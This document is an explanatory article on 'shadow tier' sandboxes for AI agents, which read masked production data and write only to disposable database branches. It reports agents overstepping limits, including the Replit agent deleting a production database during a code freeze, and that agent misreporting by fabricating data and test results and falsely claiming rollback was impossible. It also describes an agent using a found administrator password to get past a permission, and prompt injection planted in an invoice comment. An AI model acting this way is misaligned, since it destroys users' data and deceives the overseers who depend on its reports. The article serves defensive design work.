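# Shadow-tier sandboxing for AI agents: masked production data to read, disposable environments to write in

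## What a shadow tier is and what it is meant to prevent

A shadow tier is a working environment in which an AI agent reads a company's real data with the sensitive values replaced, and writes only to a copy that the company later throws away. Engineers build shadow tiers because agents now change databases, files and settings as well as answer questions about them, and a bad change to a live system can destroy records or reach customers before anyone notices.

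### Agents, live systems and credentials

An agent, here, is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that queries a calendar, sends an email or runs a command on a computer. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the messages the model receives before its next step. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches its limit on steps.

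For example, a company might have a billing database with one table of customers, listing their names, email addresses and postcodes, and another of invoices, each with a number, a customer, an amount and a date. Whenever an invoice changes, a background job emails the customer a receipt. A faulty import has duplicated some invoices, and an employee asks an agent to remove the duplicates. The agent might query the database for invoices that share a customer, an amount and a date, then read the results to work out which are copies and which record two genuine purchases on the same day. It then sends a command to delete the copies. If it mistakes a genuine invoice for a copy, the company loses a record of money that a customer owes.

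How much that matters depends on which database receives the command. Production is the live systems and data that customers depend on. Staging is a long-lived test environment built to resemble production. The same program can act on either, and often only its credential (a password, key or token that grants access) determines which. For example, Replit is a platform where people build and publish apps with an agent's help. Its documentation page *Production databases* explains that an app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which contains an address and a password. The setting points to a development database in the workspace where the agent builds the app, and to the live database in the published app. If the two values were swapped, the same line of code run in the workspace would edit customers' records.

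### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit did not always keep the two apart. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days "vibe coding" an app with Replit's agent. This means he described the software in ordinary language and left most of the programming to the agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software or the live systems. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July and adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and invented test results.

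The agent also said that rolling back the database was impossible. Fortune reported on 23 July that this was wrong and that Lemkin had recovered the data manually.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". According to SaaStr, it was possible because a single database served both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. Only a written instruction protected the live records. Most retellings also say that the agent "panicked" when its queries came back empty, but this is poor evidence of the cause, because it came from the agent in answer to Lemkin's questions, and the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

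According to TechTarget, Masad replied publicly on 20 July, promised automatic separation of development and production databases, and said that the agent had lacked the proper internal documentation. Replit also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent but the agent cannot make them. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was in beta soon afterwards, that staging environments were in preparation, and that Lemkin had been promised compensation.

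Replit's current documentation describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent reads live data through a replica, a read-only copy that follows the original with a slight delay. A user can test a change on a temporary, isolated copy of production before approving it. This is close to a shadow tier, but the documentation doesn't describe any masking of the data the agent reads.

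Losses of this kind have continued. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cited a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had wiped a finished season from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, however, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

### The two rules

The agent may read production data only after masking, which replaces sensitive values with substitutes that keep the format and relations the software needs. In the billing database, masking replaces a customer's name and email address with invented ones, but all of that customer's invoices must still point to the same invented person. Otherwise the agent couldn't tell which invoices are duplicates.

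Every change the agent makes must go to a disposable environment, usually a branch, which is an isolated, writable version of the database. Most branches use copy-on-write, which means they share the original data for reading and store separate versions only of what the agent changes. If the agent deletes the wrong invoices, the company discards the branch. Even when it deletes the right ones, the duplicates remain in production until somebody applies the change there. This step, called promotion, carries its own risks.

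The name "shadow tier" has no settled source, and people use it loosely. The closest published statement of the two rules is Upsun's *Evaluation guide for agent ready infrastructure*, which doesn't use the name. Upsun sells cloud environments of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. The guide requires the platform to sanitise data while cloning production, before the agent gains access to the clone. The agent should then be able to write to its clone, while production stays "strictly read-only or blocked". Read-only access is very different from blocking, because an agent that can still read production can see unmasked customer data there, and masking the clone then achieves very little.

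Shadow mode is a different practice, despite the similar name. In shadow mode, an agent runs beside a live process on the same inputs, and people compare its output with the live result but don't use it. The billing agent would list the invoices it proposes to delete, and the company would compare that list with a clerk's work. This is a reasonable test of judgement on single decisions, but it works poorly for tasks with several steps. If the software fakes a success response to each attempted write, the agent might "create" a corrected invoice and then look up its number, and the lookup would fail because the invoice doesn't exist. In a shadow tier, the invoice exists on the branch, so the agent can continue.

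Both rules narrow the broader idea of a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing and evaluating AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The definition excludes any environment that lacks a meaningful boundary or produces no evidence. The evidence requirement is easy to overlook in a shadow tier. If a company discards a branch without a record of what the agent did there, it has protected production but has no basis for deciding whether to promote the change.

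A survey of the software that surrounds language models, by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, offers a way to place the shadow tier among other permissions. It separates three levels:

| Tier | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Browse a code repository, retrieve information, inspect code without running it, analyse logs |
| Sandbox-edit | Change files, run tests and install temporary software inside an isolated workspace |
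| Full-access | Use the network and credentials, deploy or publish software, delete files destructively, rewrite a project's recorded history |

The survey argues that actions at the full-access level should require a person's approval, because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. A shadow tier belongs with sandbox-edit, but the survey is mainly about code, and a workspace full of code may contain no personal data. A workspace that holds a company's customer records needs masking as well as isolation. The table also shows how a shadow tier can fail by accident. If the copied billing system still holds a working key for the email service, the agent can send real email, which is a full-access power, from inside what everyone believes is a sandbox.

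### What can go wrong, and what the environment has to guarantee

*The Need for Agentic Data Environments* (2026), from Columbia University's Data, Agents, and Processes Lab, describes the underlying problem as a shift from reading data to writing it. It compares an agent that retrieves financial records to estimate revenue with one that files the taxes. Mistakes by the first produce wrong answers, while the second overwrites earlier filings and submits legally binding documents. The lab argues that the benefits of automation build up gradually, but the harm is abrupt and currently has no effective upper limit, so greater reliability alone will not persuade companies to use agents. Companies need guarantees, it argues, and those have to come from the environment in which the agent works. The argument introduces the lab's own research agenda, and "guarantee" is a strong word for any real software.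 Still, its practical point seems right, since an environment with no path to the live invoices protects them whatever the reason for a bad command.

Some of these losses are mistakes. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that it had accidentally deleted the current syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were recoverable from Dropbox. Other losses come from excessive persistence, where an agent meets an obstacle and gets around it in a way nobody wanted, as in the deletion of the software company PocketOS's production database. For example, a billing agent that lacks permission to delete invoices might find an administrator's password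 in a configuration file and use it.

The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read. For example, a customer might type into an invoice's comment field that whoever processes the record should first export the customer table. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used general-purpose agents and found that all of them put trusted instructions and untrusted data into one shared context, the text on which the model bases its next step. Written safety guidance sits in that same context, and later text can override it. A shadow tier does not fix this weakness in the model, but it limits what a successful attack can accomplish, because a malicious deletion affects only a branch and the exported customers are invented.

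To deliver this, the environment has to provide three guarantees, and a system can keep one of them while breaking another.

Production state must remain unchanged. Telling an agent to work on copies does not ensure this, and neither does giving it a folder that looks like a copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to copy the relevant files, test repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the mechanism is ordinary, and the same could happen with a database branch that still contains a connection to its original.

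Sensitive data must stay hidden, and an agent can expose it before writing anything. Every row that a query returns is added to the messages sent to the model, so if an outside company runs the model, the row leaves the organization. Even a perfectly isolated branch therefore fails to keep customer records hidden if they are unmasked. However, Upsun notes that scrubbing the data too aggressively can destroy the relationships that someone needs to reproduce a fault.

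A shadow tier must also keep the agent's actions from affecting the outside world. tianpan.co's *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real* (2026) describes an unnamed team that had taken sensible precautions, with read-only replicas of the production database, a mock payment service and synthetic users. An agent ran through the procedure for overdue accounts, and three minutes later a real former customer replied to a payment reminder. The email tool held a production key, which a developer had swapped in because the test version allowed only five emails an hour, too few for work on templates. The customer's address had come from an old data export used to fill a test. This is a single anecdote that nobody can verify, but the same kind of failure could occur in the billing example. The agent deletes a duplicate on the branch, the copied receipt job detects an invoice change, and a customer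 receives an email about something that never happened in production.

Engineers who accept all of this still disagree about where the agent should work. Advocates of full separation would give an agent under test no production data and no connection to production, so the billing agent would practise on invented customers and duplicates. Advocates of the shadow tier answer that the agent needs the irregularities in the company's real data, and that masking and disposable writes make this safe enough. Advocates of held effects would let the agent work on the live billing system, but would hold each deletion and email it requests until after a check.

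## The case for keeping agents away from production altogether

Long before AI agents, many organisations told their developers to experiment only in environments with no route to live systems. Advocates of full separation would apply the same rule to agents. The *Sandbox Policy* of the UK Cabinet Office, a central government department, sets such a rule for the temporary cloud environments in which the department's technical staff build prototypes. The policy, last reviewed in October 2025, does not mention AI agents, but its reasons apply equally well to them.

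Staff must not "connect a sandbox to any live production system, service, or network". They also must not put live, sensitive or personally identifiable data in one. They must use synthetic data (invented records) or anonymised data (real records that nobody should be able to trace back to a person). The policy requires complete isolation to stop experimental code from disturbing live services and to protect production from weaknesses in the test environment.

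The Cabinet Office policy counts configuration secrets as production data, along with database contents and files uploaded by users. Copying a billing system with its live passwords and keys is therefore a breach, even if nobody uses them.

Masked invoices might count as anonymised if nobody could link them back to customers, but that is hard to show. The rule on connections is stricter, and a copy-on-write branch that still reads from the live database's storage would probably break it.

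### What the security standards require

Three major security standards also call for separation, but they are more permissive about data. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST finalised Release 5.2.0 in August 2025, but the new and revised requirements listed in its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* do not cover the safeguards discussed below. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to its 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

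The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that handle payment cards. Version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024, and the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) still list it as the current version. The account of the clauses below is based on AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.31* and ISMS Directory's *Test information* for ISO, and on WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3* and *Requirement 6.5.5* for PCI DSS.

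| Standard | Separating test from production | Live data in tests |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | CM-4(1): analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live one | SA-3(2): approve, document and control any use, and protect the test environment at the same level as the data. PM-25: minimise personal data in tests, and authorise it where a test requires it |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 8.31: separate and secure development, test and production environments | 8.33: select, protect and manage test information appropriately |
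| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | 6.5.3: separate pre-production from production, and enforce this with access controls | 6.5.5: use no live card numbers, unless the test environment is part of the protected card-data environment and meets all applicable requirements |

None of the three standards bans live data from tests outright. NIST comes closest in its explanation of CM-4(1), which calls for enough separation that tests don't affect live operations and live information doesn't "inadvertently" reach the test environment, but this still allows a deliberate, approved transfer. NIST also advises organisations to use placeholder data when they can. On the ISO standard, ISMS Directory advises against production data in tests but accepts it after masking, and High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information* adds that organisations should authorise and log each transfer and delete the data immediately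 after use. A carefully run shadow tier could therefore satisfy all three standards, so advocates of full separation can't claim that any of them requires it.

The standards do support an argument about cost, because a test environment that holds live data takes on production's obligations. If a company copies card numbers from its billing database into a test environment, that environment must meet every PCI requirement that applies to it as a store of card data. The Australian government's rule, which myctrl.tools' *ISM-1420* reproduces, similarly bars production data from testing unless the test environment is as secure as production. A sandbox that holds only invented invoices needs much less protection.

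None of these clauses is specific to agents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed sets of controls adapted for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents.

### Why advocates want no link at all

An agent cannot misuse a connection to the live database if its sandbox has no password for the database and no network route to it. This protects against mistakes, excessive persistence and prompt injection all at once, whereas a company that relies on the agent's instructions or permissions has to guard against each separately.

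tianpan.co's *Simulation Environments for Agent Testing* describes two designs that differ on exactly this point. In "tool isolation", the agent runs on real infrastructure, and developers redirect the dangerous tools, such as email and payments, to harmless versions. Any tool they forget to redirect remains live. In "agent isolation", the whole agent runs in an environment with no credentials and no network access except to a proxy, a program that receives every tool call and decides what to do with it. The agent gets only a session token, a session identifier and the proxy's address. However, tianpan.co's proxy may still forward some calls to real systems. Under strict full separation, the proxy couldn't have production credentials either.

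An auditor can also check fairly easily that a link is absent. According to WithPCI, PCI DSS assessors examine written policies, network documentation and the configuration of network security controls. For the billing sandbox, they might confirm that no network rule allows traffic to the live database and that no live credential appears in the sandbox's settings. A shadow tier requires more judgement, because somebody has to decide whether every column is masked well enough.

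An audit only describes the network on the day it is done, though. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.3* notes that the separation may be logical rather than physical, so test and production can share equipment while software settings keep them apart. A developer can change a setting a week after the audit. The team whose test agent emailed a real former customer lost its separation this way, when a developer put a live key into the email tool.

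The remaining argument is that synthetic records expose no one, even if the sandbox leaks or an outside company that runs the model keeps every row it receives, because the people in those rows are invented. This holds when a generator picks names from a list and amounts from a range, since it uses no customer data. But a statistical model fitted to real invoices can sometimes reproduce them, especially unusual ones.

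### Generating the invoices

A generator starts from the schema, which defines the database's tables and columns. A company can export the schema without any rows. The schema includes constraints, which are rules that the database enforces. In the billing database, for example, every invoice number must be unique and every invoice must belong to an existing customer. The generator therefore creates the customers first, then invoices that refer to them, and the database rejects any row that breaks a rule. Given the same seed, the number from which it derives its random choices, the generator produces the same records each time, so engineers can compare one run of an agent with the next.

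Valid invoices are easy to produce this way, but realistic duplicates are much harder. The constraints cannot describe the duplicates, because the live database accepted them in the first place. An engineer would have to tell the generator several things about the faulty import and the business around it:

- How a copy differs from its original. Each copy needs a new invoice number, because numbers are unique. The import might also have misread a time zone and moved some invoices to the next day, in which case a search for matching dates would miss them.
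- Where the copies occur. An import that ran twice would duplicate a whole night's invoices, while one that retried after errors would duplicate scattered ones.
- Which genuine invoices look like copies, such as those for two identical purchases on the same day.
- Which other records refer to the copies. If a customer paid the copy instead of the original, deleting the copy leaves a payment without an invoice.

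Suppose the generator makes 10,000 different invoices, copies 200 of them exactly except for their numbers, and adds 50 pairs of genuine same-day purchases. An agent that deletes one invoice from every pair with the same customer, amount and date makes 250 deletions, 50 of which remove genuine records. The test can measure this error exactly because the generator kept a list of the copies it made. This is a clear advantage over production data, which have no such list. But if the engineer had forgotten to include genuine same-day purchases, the same agent would have scored perfectly.

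tianpan.co illustrates the problem with an agent that passes all 47 of its tests. None of the tests includes a customer note containing profanity, a record with zero attachments or a timestamp from before the system's launch, and production has all three. The figures are only an illustration, but the problem is a serious one for full separation. An engineer can learn about such cases by talking to billing staff, or by studying production and recording the patterns without copying the rows. By the time the engineer understands the duplicates well enough to imitate them, though, writing a query to remove them may take little extra work. Synthetic data make more sense for a task that an agent will repeat every month than for a single cleanup.

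### Imitating the services around the database

The billing agent may also need to send emails or issue refunds, so the sandbox needs substitutes for those services. The simplest is a mock, which returns a prepared reply to each request and so, like shadow mode, works poorly for multi-step tasks. A fake keeps state, so the agent can create a refund and look it up later.

tianpan.co recommends concentrating on the tools whose effects are hard to reverse, usually three to six in an agent's toolkit. For email and payments, it recommends fakes that follow the real service's interface exactly, record every call and never carry it out. These fakes can also enforce the order of steps. For example, an email fake might refuse to send a message until the agent has validated the recipient's address, which would reveal a mistake that a mock would let through. Engineers can then test the sequence of the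 agent's calls as well as the final result.

According to tianpan.co, lightweight mocks are sufficient for tools that only read. This is poor advice for the invoice task, where the hardest part is reading the records and telling copies from genuine invoices. A mock that returns a few plausible query results would barely test that.

StrongDM, whose software manages user permissions across connected services, has built much larger imitations. Its *Digital Twin Universe* describes working clones of the login service Okta, the task tracker Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. The company runs thousands of test scenarios an hour against them, without usage limits or charges from the real providers, and can test failures that would be dangerous on live services. Having no usage limits also helps safety by removing the temptation to swap in a live key when a test service is too restrictive.

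StrongDM says that accurate clones of large online services were always possible but never made economic sense. Its own clones suggest that this has changed, at least for a company with the skill to build them. Willison, who saw a demonstration, wrote that the clones impressed him most, but a demonstration is weak evidence of how closely they match the originals. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises a related worry about StrongDM's approach. Tests are useful partly because the tester makes different assumptions from the programmer, and this difference shrinks when the same AI model writes the code and evaluates it. Clones could have the same problem. If one model writes both an imitation payment service and the software that calls it, it may misread the provider's documentation the same way both times, so that every test passes but the real service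 rejects the request.

### Starting each run afresh

After each run, the company should destroy the environment and build a new one. Otherwise, the first run would already have removed the duplicates, and on the second run a test that counts the remaining copies would pass even if the agent did nothing. tianpan.co reports that shared staging databases cause this problem, because records from earlier runs accumulate until nobody knows what an agent is being tested against. It recommends small isolated environments that start in under two seconds. The reset has to cover the fakes as well as the database, because a test for double sending will give the wrong answer if the email fake still holds messages from the previous run.

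### Cost, drift and the reply

These environments are expensive to build, and they drift out of date as production changes. If someone adds a column to the live invoice table, or the payment provider changes an error message, the sandbox still imitates the old system. tianpan.co warns that the code needed to fill a fully realistic simulation with data can become almost as complex as the company's production data pipeline. Greater realism also slows testing, and if the tests take 45 minutes and a team releases software several times a day, developers will start to skip them.

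Some things can't be tested even in a good imitation of production. The PCI Security Standards Council does not allow assessors to complete an assessment in a test environment, because they couldn't perform many of the necessary tests there. For instance, they couldn't confirm that audit logs capture the right information until the system is in use. tianpan.co favours isolated simulation for routine tests, but it still recommends trying an agent on about 1% of real traffic to find problems that no simulation will reveal, which means the agent is no longer fully separated from production.

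For some tasks, a company can avoid connecting the agent to the live database. The billing agent could write a deletion script in the sandbox, and an engineer could review it and run it on the live database. This works if a rule can identify the duplicates, but not if the agent has to read each invoice's comments and decide case by case.

Advocates of full separation reply that engineers can measure and repair drift, but a company can't retrieve customer records once a stranger has copied them. An automated job can compare the sandbox's schema with production's every night. Another can send the same requests to a fake and to the provider's official test account, then report any difference in the replies so that an engineer can update the fake. Neither job gives the agent a connection to production.

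This is a good reason to keep unmasked customer records away from an agent under test, but a weaker reason to accept an unrealistic sandbox, because drift can also cause permanent harm. An agent that learned the wrong lesson from synthetic invoices may later email thousands of real customers. Measuring drift also reveals only the differences that somebody thought to compare. If nobody knows that the import moved some invoices to the next day, nobody will check whether the synthetic invoices moved too.

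## The case for masked production data and disposable writes

Advocates of the shadow tier begin with errors nobody knows about, such as dates the import shifted. They argue that an agent can find these errors by reading the real invoices, and that it can explore freely as long as its changes never leave a disposable copy.

### What an agent learns from real rows

Upsun uses the term "organic state divergence" for the quirks, schema changes and unusual user inputs that a database accumulates over the years and that clean test accounts lack. Neon, which sells a version of the open-source database PostgreSQL with built-in branching, adds that a query that runs well in staging may time out in production, where the number of rows is different. An agent speeding up a slow query therefore needs production's volume as well as its quirks. InfoQ (2025) describes a product from the database company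 Tiger Data that lets an agent copy production within seconds and test new indexes (structures that speed up searches) on the copy. All three companies sell products that address the problem they describe, and neither Upsun nor Neon measures how often agents fail for lack of real data.

*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Columbia University, gives a more specific hypothetical example. A user asks an agent how many sales activities each account has, and the database has tables called ActivityHistory, Task and Event. An agent that relies on the table names may count the rows in ActivityHistory, but that table is only a log of changes, and the activities are in Task and Event. The agent can find this out by looking at a few rows.

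Agents do a lot of this looking. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks that each required information from two separate databases. The model attempted every task twice and averaged 12.67 queries per attempt. Only 1.26 of these, on average, tried to answer the complete task, and the rest explored tables and columns or tested parts of the query. When the researchers added a hint, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38 queries. Written guidance can therefore replace some exploration, but the model still looked at the data. Newer models are much stronger than o3 and may need fewer queries.

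Exploration becomes dangerous when the agent has to write data to learn something. Suppose the billing agent deletes every invoice that shares a customer, an amount and a date with an earlier one, and then finds 15 payments that no longer belong to any invoice. It discovers the problem only because it actually made the deletions. On a branch, it can undo them, change its rule to keep whichever copy the customer paid, and try again.

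Liu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent looks for a new crew for a delayed flight. Assigning each candidate crew would require dozens of updates to several databases. The agent can try the alternatives on separate branches, present them to a person and roll back those the person rejects. They also report that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. They don't explain how they counted, but it makes sense that a program would discard its attempts more readily than a person who had spent hours on one.

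### Why state and data need separate protection

Ang and colleagues argue that an environment for agents must enforce two properties. State safety means that an agent's experiments can't corrupt the databases, files and settings that others rely on. Data safety means that information goes only where it is allowed. They rely on branching for state safety and on "data flow control" for data safety, which enforces rules on what an agent may derive from the data and where it may send the result.

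Neither mechanism can replace the other. Rules that keep customer details inside the company don't stop the agent from deleting the wrong invoice, and the researchers say an agent with free access to sensitive data is unsafe no matter how well the environment manages its changes.

A shadow tier keeps the branching half of this design but replaces data flow control with masking. This is simpler to set up, because the company can mask sensitive values once instead of tracking them through every query, file and message. It is also more limited, because an agent can't do tasks that need the real values, such as checking whether two differently spelled names belong to the same customer.

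The Columbia group also points out that an agent's state extends beyond the database. Suppose the billing agent runs a Python program that keeps a list of the invoices it has already deleted. If the company rewinds only the database, the invoices return but the program still lists them as deleted, so it may skip them on the next attempt. If the company rewinds only the program, deletions from the abandoned attempt stay in the database. A correct branch has to capture the database and the program's state at the same moment.

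The researchers propose using a component's own branching if it has any, and otherwise copying the state of the whole operating system, including files, running programs and the terminal session. Their lab, DAPLab, has built StateFork, which gives developers one set of commands to create an environment, run programs in it, take snapshots and restore them. The same commands work whether the agent runs in a container or a virtual machine, the two common ways to isolate software on a shared computer.

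### One session from start to finish

For the duplicate invoices, a session in a shadow tier could run as follows:

1. The company takes a snapshot of the billing database, which preserves its state at one moment, or uses a read replica that follows production.
2. It masks the customers' names, email addresses and other sensitive values.
3. It creates a branch from the masked data.
4. It issues a credential that works only on that branch.
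5. The agent looks for duplicates and deletes them on the branch.
6. The company saves a record of the changes somewhere outside the branch.
7. It destroys the branch and cancels the credential.

Products order the early steps differently. *Data anonymization*, Neon's documentation for a beta feature, puts branching before masking. Neon creates a branch that contains the real data, an engineer chooses a masking rule for each sensitive column, and the software overwrites those columns. Nobody can connect to the branch during the overwriting. In Neon's web console, however, the engineer chooses the rules after the branch exists, so the agent should not receive its credential until masking has finished.

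The company can then create a new branch from the masked one for every session. A new branch starts with exactly its parent's data, so each session gets masked values. Branching directly from production would copy the real ones. Xata, another company that sells branching, warns that plain branches include all the private data in the original. If an engineer masks an ordinary Neon branch by hand and later resets it to match production, the reset restores the real data. Neon's purpose-built anonymised branches currently don't allow resets.

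It is easy to give the agent a password that also works on production. According to Neon's *Protected branches*, accounts on a new branch keep their passwords from the parent by default, so an agent with a password for its branch needs only production's address to connect to production. If the company marks production as protected, a feature of Neon's paid plans, Neon generates new passwords for every branch created from it. The masked branch needs this protection too. Otherwise the agent's password would also open the masked copy from which all later sessions start, and one bad session could corrupt the data for all of them.

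A simpler method is to create a new account for the agent on its branch once the branch exists. Databricks' *Branches* explains that in Lakebase, its PostgreSQL service, accounts and permissions created on one branch have no effect on any other. The agent's account would then not exist in production.

The record of changes matters because copying the whole masked branch back to production would replace real customers with invented ones. The company instead needs a list of individual changes, such as "delete invoice 1042", that somebody can check and apply to production. The list is useful only if invoice 1042 is the same invoice on the branch and in production, so the company shouldn't mask invoice numbers. *Anonymized Replica*, a tutorial for PostgreSQL Anonymizer, the masking software that Neon uses, gives similar advice for a different reason. If a replica masks primary keys, the columns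 that identify each row, it can no longer match later updates and deletions from production to the rows they should change.

Finally, the shadow tier has to delete the branch. Xata's *Postgres your agents create for themselves* recommends creating a database when a task starts and deleting it when the task ends, but a program that crashes mid-task may never run the delete command. Neon's web console sets new anonymised branches to delete automatically after a day, but branches created through its API have no expiry date by default. An automated shadow tier would normally use the API, so it should set an expiry date when it creates the branch.

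### Diverting writes inside the database

Engineers can capture an agent's writes in the database itself or in the storage beneath it. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (Roy and Hölzel, 2026) presents agent-cow, an open-source library that works inside an ordinary PostgreSQL database. Roy and Hölzel built it to evaluate agents, but note that companies could also use it as an everyday safeguard against unwanted writes.

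The library first renames the invoices table to invoices_base. This base table keeps the production rows. It then creates a changes table, invoices_changes, with the same columns plus four more: the agent's session, the operation that made the change, the time, and whether the agent deleted the row. Last, it creates a view called invoices, which is a stored query that programs can use as if it were a table. Because the view has the table's old name, the billing software and the agent can send the same commands as before.

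When the agent reads from the view, the database runs the stored query. The query takes the rows in the base table, replaces any the agent has changed in this session with the newer versions from the changes table, leaves out any the agent has deleted, and adds any invoices the agent has created.

A view has no storage of its own, so writes need an extra mechanism. PostgreSQL lets engineers attach an INSTEAD OF trigger to a view, and the database runs the trigger's code in place of the requested write. When the agent updates an invoice, the trigger copies the row, applies the update to the copy, and stores the copy in the changes table with the session's details. If the agent deletes an invoice, the trigger stores a copy marked as deleted.

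Suppose the import recorded invoice 1043 as 4 March instead of 3 March, and also created invoice 1042 as a duplicate of 1041. The agent corrects the date of 1043 and deletes 1042:

| Invoice | Base table, before and after | Changes table, after | Agent's view, before | Agent's view, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Customer 7, £120, 3 March | No row | Customer 7, £120, 3 March | Customer 7, £120, 3 March |
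| 1042 | Customer 7, £120, 3 March | Customer 7, £120, 3 March; operation 2; deleted: yes | Customer 7, £120, 3 March | No row |
| 1043 | Customer 9, £80, 4 March | Customer 9, £80, 3 March; operation 1; deleted: no | Customer 9, £80, 4 March | Customer 9, £80, 3 March |

The base table has not changed. A second agent with its own session would still see all three invoices in their original form, because the view applies only the current session's changes. The company can later review the session's changes in the changes table, then commit them to the base table or discard them.

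The billing software has to attach a session and an operation number to each of the agent's requests. Roy and Hölzel needed about 250 lines of code to do this and manage the sessions in Plane, an open-source project-management application.

The agent reads live production rows through the view, so if a clerk adds an invoice during the session, the agent can see it immediately. Once the agent changes a row, however, it sees its own copy of that row. If the agent corrects the date of invoice 1043 and the clerk then corrects the amount, the agent still sees the old amount. A careless commit of the whole copy could then undo the clerk's correction.

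The view isolates the agent's writes, but because it reads live data without masking, an agent that queries the customer table receives real names and email addresses. For a shadow tier, the company would have to add masking to the view, so that the stored query replaces those values before returning them.

Committing the agent's changes can also overwrite real data with masked values. Suppose the agent corrects a customer's postcode. The trigger receives the row as it appears in the masked view, with an invented email address, and stores that row in the changes table. If the company later commits the whole row, the invented address overwrites the real one and the customer stops receiving receipts. To prevent this, the commit would have to apply only the fields the agent changed. Crunchy Data's *Hide sensitive data from a “masked” user*, a guide to masking at query time, takes the stricter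 position that masked accounts shouldn't be able to insert, update or delete data at all.

The same arrangement works for files. AgentFS, from the database company Turso, leaves the original files untouched, stores new and modified files in a separate layer, and uses a small marker to hide each deleted file. A 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes needs about 1 MB of additional space. But the first edit to any file stores a full copy of it, so changing one line of a large file takes up as much additional space as the file itself.

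### Sharing unchanged storage between branches

A database stores rows in fixed-size blocks called pages, usually 8 kilobytes each in PostgreSQL. Storage-level branching works on these pages rather than on tables. According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, a new branch is only a pointer to its parent's state at one moment, and it stores only the pages it changes. When the agent deletes invoice 1042, the database writes a new version of the page that contained it, and only the agent's branch uses that version. Production still uses the old page and shares all other pages with the branch.

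Neon can do this because it separates the program that runs queries from the storage. It records every write in a log and gives each log entry a sequence number. Storage servers use the log to build pages, adding new versions instead of altering old ones. To create a branch, Neon records the parent and a sequence number. When the agent reads a page it hasn't changed, the storage servers supply the parent's version as of that number. An engineer could branch from the moment just after the faulty import, even if it happened last week, provided Neon still has the history for that period.

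The branch therefore doesn't update with production, unlike agent-cow's view. If a clerk adds an invoice after the company creates the branch, the agent won't see it. But every branch has its own computing power, according to Neon's *The building blocks*, so a badly written query from the agent can't slow down the live billing system. An agent that works through agent-cow's view, by contrast, shares a database server with the customers.

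Dolt, a database from DoltHub, shares data between versions when the content is identical. It divides each table into chunks and identifies each chunk by a hash, a short code computed from the chunk's contents. Identical chunks have the same hash, so Dolt stores them only once. The chunks form a tree in which each higher chunk lists the hashes of the ones below it, up to a single root hash for the entire database (DoltHub, 2024). If the agent deletes an invoice, the chunk that contained it and every chunk above it get new hashes. The two versions share all the other chunks, whose hashes stay the same.

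The tree also makes it quick to find out what the agent changed. Dolt compares the root hashes of two versions and looks further only where the hashes differ. According to DoltHub's *Prolly Trees*, comparison time depends on the size of the difference, not the size of the database. If the agent deletes 200 invoices out of ten million, Dolt can list those 200 without reading the rest. DoltHub (2026) recommends giving each agent its own branch, so that a person can review the list, undo any change that looks wrong and merge the others into the live data.

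If the company creates a Dolt branch from production, masks it and lets the agent work there, Dolt treats the masking as another set of changes. A plain merge would then copy the invented names into production along with the deletions. To avoid this, the company would have to apply only the changes the agent made after the masking.

Page-based systems leave more of this work to the company. A changed page shows that a block of data is different, but not that somebody deleted an invoice, so the company has to log the agent's commands or compare the tables itself. Databricks can reset a branch to match its parent but can't reset the parent to match the branch, and it tells users to move schema changes into production with separate migration tools.

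Most of these systems were designed for people who keep a few branches for a long time, and none of the databases that Ang and colleagues tested completed their benchmark of agent workloads.

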